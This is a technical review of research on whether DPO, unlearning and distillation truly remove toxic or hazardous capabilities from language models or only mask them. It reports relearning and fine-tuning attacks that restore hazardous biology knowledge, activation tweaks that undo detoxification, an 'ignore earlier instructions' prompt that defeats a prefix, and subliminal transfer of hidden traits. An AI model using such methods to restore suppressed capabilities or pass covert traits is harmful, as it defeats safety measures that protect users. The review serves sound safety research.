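Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic and then examined how the network had changed. The average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

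They concentrated on the feed-forward layers, each of which computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the network's internal representation of the text so far, and kᵢ and vᵢ are weights called keys and values. The function σ is close to zero unless x·kᵢ is large. Each value raises the scores of certain words, and its key determines which texts activate it. In GPT-2 Medium, some values raised the scores of insults and obscenities.

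DPO barely changed these values. It made small changes throughout the network, which together shifted x away from the keys that activated the toxic values. To confirm this, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied seven of those keys by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

The trained model therefore resembles a combined system whose correction is in its weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect this happens because DPO penalizes the model for differing from the original. The penalty protects the model's other abilities but also favors the smallest change that stops the toxic text.

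*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined the same GPT-2 model and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters. It calls the explanation based on a few toxic neurons incomplete, because that explanation assumes toxicity is confined to a small part of the network. If toxicity is more widespread, amplifying seven keys may not undo DPO as well in other models. That would make the masking harder to reverse by hand, but it wouldn't mean DPO had removed the toxicity.

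### Hazardous knowledge that comes back

DPO aims to change what a model prefers to write, so methods designed for forgetting might do better. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with two such methods, RMU and NPO. The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each method and after attempts to recover the knowledge.

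| Condition | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or safety training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With internal activations altered and weights unchanged | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

This experiment has no retrained reference, which would normally make it hard to tell recovery from new learning. But the ten unrelated examples didn't contain the missing facts, and altering the activations didn't train the model further, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

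NPO was the most resistant of the three, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that its unlearning is deeper. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

Łucki and colleagues left out a method that filters prompts before they reach the model. It outperforms the others, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so it doesn't meet their definition of unlearning. Logit-offset methods wouldn't meet it either. RMU and NPO do change the weights, but in this experiment most of the knowledge remained.

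In a stricter relearning test, researchers retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and then test it on the others. If the model recovers those too, it can't have learned them from the new examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 work by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods. It attributes this weakness to how most methods change the model's internal representations. They separate forgotten from retained material mainly along a few dominant directions, and relearning easily reverses that separation. The paper proposes a method that also separates the material along minor directions, and models unlearned this way recovered markedly less on questions about hacking.

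Shankar and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that gradient ascent moves the finished model's weights to a new point instead of retracing the steps by which the model learned the material. This leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

Some methods resist relearning better. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a method for models that answer questions about images. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on the forgotten material only from 29.3% to 30.6%, even though training continued until accuracy stopped rising. So changing the weights doesn't always allow rapid relearning, at least for this kind of visual knowledge.

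### Training the base model on the steered outputs

*Divergence Decoding* combines the two approaches by using a steered system to train a new model. The teacher is the linear version of the combined system, with all its parts frozen. The student starts as a copy of the base model and trains on the forget set. At each token, training reduces

T² · KL( softmax(z_S/T) ‖ softmax(z̃/T) )

where z_S and z̃ are the logits of the student and the combined system, and T is the temperature. The student's distribution comes first in the divergence, so the loss is largest when the student favors a token that the combined system makes unlikely, such as the next word of a memorized answer.

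On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, the student scored 0.51 for memorization, 0.89 for privacy and 0.95 for utility, each a little below the retrained reference's score. Most of the training settings tested beat the earlier methods. On MUSE, good settings were harder to find, but the best student still outperformed the earlier methods on questions about the forgotten articles.

Distillation solves several practical problems with steering. The finished student runs alone, so an operator can't load the wrong auxiliary model or forget to load one. A company can also delete the anti-expert after training, along with its copy of the unwanted material. If it also deletes the original weights, nobody can recover the behavior from the company's files just by switching off a correction.

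Whether distillation saves computation depends on how much the company uses the model. *Divergence Decoding* estimates that distillation becomes cheaper than steering once the model has processed

(3N/(2n) + 1) · E · D

tokens, where N and n are the parameters of the base model and of each auxiliary model, E is the number of passes through the forget set, and D is the number of tokens in it. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models and ten passes, this is 130 times the size of the forget set. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the frozen base model inside the teacher, which would raise the figure to about 170. Either way, a busy chatbot would soon pass that point if the forget set were small.

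Distillation also protects against prompts that undo an instruction. *DUET* (2026) starts with a model that avoids questions about Harry Potter because of a prefix added to its prompt, and trains a student to do the same without the prefix. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions largely defeated the prefix but had much less effect on the student. The student has no prefix to ignore, just as a distilled combined system has no auxiliary model to remove. But neither fact shows that the weights no longer contain the material the model was meant to forget.

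*Divergence Decoding* offers two pieces of evidence that distillation changes more than the surface. First, the student matched the reference under repeated sampling, though this tests only outputs. Second, the experimenters calculated the distillation loss on the base model and, without updating any weights, measured the size of its gradient at each layer to see where training would change the network. The gradient was present in every layer and largest in the middle ones, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. The paper concludes that the distillation isn't just a patch on the final layers.

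This is evidence against a patch confined to the last layers, but the effect on the stored facts remains unclear. A gradient measured before training shows which weights would initially have the most influence on the loss, but not whether changing them erases a fact or makes the network bypass it. DPO also changed weights throughout GPT-2 Medium, yet the toxic values remained.

A relearning test would be more informative, but *Divergence Decoding* doesn't include one, either in its main experiments or in its appendix.

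### Equal outputs from different starting weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model loses a capability when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. They ran the test in two settings, using models small enough to train from scratch.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
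| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text |
| Retrained reference's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps with more English text in place of multiplication and division |
| Relearning test | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens, mixing the removed operations with English |

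The arithmetic examples included equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and short word problems about sharing cookies or combining collections of marbles.

In each setting, two students learned to reproduce the output probabilities of the retrained reference, which Lee, Foote and colleagues call the oracle. One student started as the original model, which had both capabilities, and the other started from random weights with the same architecture. Both trained on text of both kinds, including Korean in the language setting, and their KL divergence from the reference fell almost to zero.

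The experimenters then fine-tuned both students and the reference on the capability to be removed. They tried ten learning rates and used the highest recovery at each point in the test, because a badly chosen learning rate can make any model look resistant. The student that started as the original model recovered the capability quickly in both settings. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the reference.

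The two students had the same architecture, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Before the relearning, tests of their answers to Korean text would hardly have distinguished them. In this report's terms, the first student's Korean was only masked, even though its outputs matched the reference far more closely than those of any logit-offset system described earlier.

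A likely explanation is that training changes the weights only while the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. Once they match, the loss is close to zero and training stops, whatever else the weights contain. A student that starts with knowledge of Korean can therefore match the teacher by disconnecting that knowledge from its outputs, while a student that starts from random weights has no such knowledge to disconnect.

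### Distilling a model that only hides the capability

A company that wants to remove a capability usually has no oracle to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with the original model after ordinary unlearning. They used GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, the last of which trains a model to give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens on the forget set. As expected, the unlearned models recovered the capability quickly when retrained. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a student starting from random weights.

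The students were much more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and in some cases relearned almost as slowly as the reference. They had seen plenty of Korean during distillation, but they learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions rather than the words that came next. A MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean text are almost uniform, so they contain very little information about the language.

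The result of distillation depends on how well the teacher hides the capability and how much of its other ability it keeps. In the arithmetic setting, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher did better on both counts, with 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU teacher still helped, but its student was less resistant than the MaxEnt teacher's.

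This result is useful because filtering the training data would require a developer to label all of it. The unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data, and the distillation used unlabeled text. But training a student from random weights takes about as much compute as training the original model.

### Damaging the weights before distillation

To reduce that cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It starts with an unlearned model and damages a copy of it, then trains the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged one. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, the student's starting weights are

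θ_start = (1 − m)·θ + m·β·N

The fraction m controls how much of the old weights to replace, and β controls the size of the noise. When m is 0, the student starts as the unlearned model, and when both m and β are 1, it starts from random weights. Training stops when the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or completes one full pass through the training data.

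More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. In the language setting, replacing 20% of the weights' values had a noticeable effect, and resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation spent. The arithmetic setting needed at least 55% to improve meaningfully. The fraction m mattered much more than the size of the noise. Shrinking all the weights, with β at zero, could also work.

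At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee, Foote and colleagues report that this took 60% to 80% of the computation, measured in training steps, but each step of distillation also has to run the teacher. Training a model is usually estimated to take three times as much computation per token as running it, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. The total would then be about 80% to 107% of the computation for retraining, and the main saving would be in labeling the data.

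UNDO also resisted relearning better than several other methods, including UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own logits without first damaging the weights. Of the methods compared, UNDIAL is the closest to distilled Divergence Decoding.

The results were weaker on a larger, ready-made model, Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues used UNDO to try to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 5 percentage points. Other robust methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability.

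The researchers had to keep the damage mild, with m at 0.25, because they couldn't repair anything worse. After distillation at this setting, the model scored 49% on MMLU, compared with 55% originally. With m at 0.35 it scored 37%, and with m at 0.6 it scored 25%, which is no better than guessing.

Lee, Foote and colleagues blame insufficient training. They distilled Gemma 2 2B on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had trained it on. In the two smaller settings, repairing a model with m at 0.6 took about 20% and 35% of the original amount of training text. At those percentages, Gemma 2 2B would need 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. They point out that a large AI company could afford this, but their experiments don't show that it would work at that scale.

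### What this suggests about distilled steering

The student in *Divergence Decoding* starts as the base model, like the student that quickly relearned Korean. We infer, though neither paper tested it, that this student probably also masks the material it was meant to forget, and would relearn it faster than the retrained reference would.

There are two reasons to expect even less removal in *Divergence Decoding* than in the Korean experiment. The student in the Korean experiment copied a real retrained reference and trained on a broad mixture of text. The student in *Divergence Decoding* copies an estimate of such a reference and trains only on the forget set.

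The distillation takes little compute because it trains on so little text. This works only because the student's starting weights already encode everything else it needs. A student with random weights couldn't learn to write English from a few hundred questions about invented authors. But those starting weights also contain the material to be forgotten.

Some differences make the inference less certain. Korean and multiplication are broad skills that took up much of the small models' training. TOFU tests a narrow set of facts about invented authors, which a much larger model learned in a short round of fine-tuning, and the weights may store such facts in a way that is easier to overwrite. Relearning also works differently for isolated facts, because training on one invented author gives a model no information about where another was born.

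TOFU would be a good place to test the inference because it already has a retrained reference model. Experimenters could train both the distilled student and the reference on half of the forgotten authors, then ask both about the other half. If the student did much better than the reference, it would have kept facts that no longer appeared in its outputs.

A combined system could also teach a student with random or damaged weights. The results of Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest that this student would be much more resistant to relearning, because it would learn about the unwanted material only through the teacher's steered outputs. However, it would need far more training text, and would learn any unwanted material that the steering failed to suppress in that text. If the correction worked in English but not in Hindi, distilling on Hindi documents about an author the system was meant to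 forget could teach the student facts about that author.

### Using contrastive decoding to clean training data

Steered outputs can also serve as ordinary training text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-3B to rewrite a collection of hateful statements, removing the toxicity but keeping the meaning. As it wrote, they lowered the logits of words favored by a smaller model they had fine-tuned on the same statements.

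The strength of the correction changed at every token. When the two models' predictions differed more, the software penalized more tokens, and each more heavily. It then produced several versions of each statement and chose one for its low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

Next, they fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The rewriting covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and the new category was disability.

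| System | Covered categories | New category | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% | 40% | 17.5 |
| GPT-2 XL with DExperts | 48% | 36% | 18.1 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on rewritten text | 18% | 19% | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 55% | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B with DExperts | 45% | 36% | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on rewritten text | 16% | 18% | 18.4 |

The logit correction contributed much of the improvement. In a simplified version of the experiment with GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning on text rewritten with the prompt alone left the share for the covered categories at 48%, and adding the correction lowered it to 26%. But the correction did almost nothing when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting.

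The fine-tuned models also wrote less varied text. For GPT-2 XL, the measure of distinct word pairs fell by about half. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from a narrower, more cautious style. Shao and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the outputs as more conservative or template-like.

They argue that cleaning the data removes toxicity at its source, unlike steering or later training. That would be true of a model trained from scratch on clean data, but the models in their experiments had already been trained on ordinary web text before they were fine-tuned on the rewritten statements. Fine-tuning on clean text could mask what the models had learned, as DPO did in GPT-2 Medium, and the experiments measured only how toxic the outputs were afterward.

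### Using contrastive decoding to create training data

The same arithmetic can also transfer a behavior into another model. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated answers to about 250,000 requests to teach models to follow instructions. They chose tokens that were much more probable under a finished chat model than under the same model before its chat training. They used a plausibility threshold to exclude tokens with a low probability under the chat model.

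They then compared students trained on these answers with students trained on answers that the chat model had written normally. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges pairs of answers, the students trained on the contrastive answers had a higher win rate for all nine combinations of teacher and student. An automatic judge rated the two sets of training answers similar in quality, so the gain probably didn't come from better answers.

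Ichinose and colleagues explain the result with an approximation. Let Δθ be the change that chat training made to the teacher's weights. If it is small, the contrastive score of a token v is about

ln p_after(v) − ln p_before(v) ≈ Δθ · ∇ ln p_before(v)

The gradient on the right is the direction of weight change that would raise the token's probability fastest. A token scores highly if this direction agrees with the change that chat training made. Training a student on text made of such tokens should therefore push it toward the same behavior. In the experiments, fine-tuning on contrastive answers did change a model's weights in a direction closer to Δθ than fine-tuning on ordinary answers did.

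The method also worked between model families, so the student learned the behavior from the text, without copying weights. This is useful for teaching a wanted behavior, but it isn't evidence that the student loses anything. Someone could also use a contrast to write training data that teaches an unwanted behavior.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Such a behavior might not be visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard any sequence that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They then ask the student to name its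 favorite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found such transfer through numbers, computer code and written reasoning, even though a filter had removed 23% to 38% of the number data because of its format. Most teachers in this research have the trait only because of a prompt or another form of steering. A temporary influence on the teacher's outputs can therefore become a lasting change in the student's weights.

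The same paper tracked seven traits through generations of models, each trained on the outputs of the last. The traits usually weakened or stayed the same. In the few cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 different colors and found that students sometimes picked up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. An evaluator who checks only for the original trait could miss this.

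The cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, student models whose training updates all their weights may not be at risk.

For the methods in this section, subliminal learning matters most when a student starts from random weights or an unrelated model, because a student that starts as the base model already contains the unwanted material. The relearning results of Lee, Foote and colleagues are reassuring. Their unlearned teachers still had hidden knowledge of Korean and multiplication, and the students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities, which carry more information than filtered text. Even so, the best students relearned almost as slowly as models that had never had those capabilities. But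 these experiments tested skills, and a preference may pass between models with much less information.
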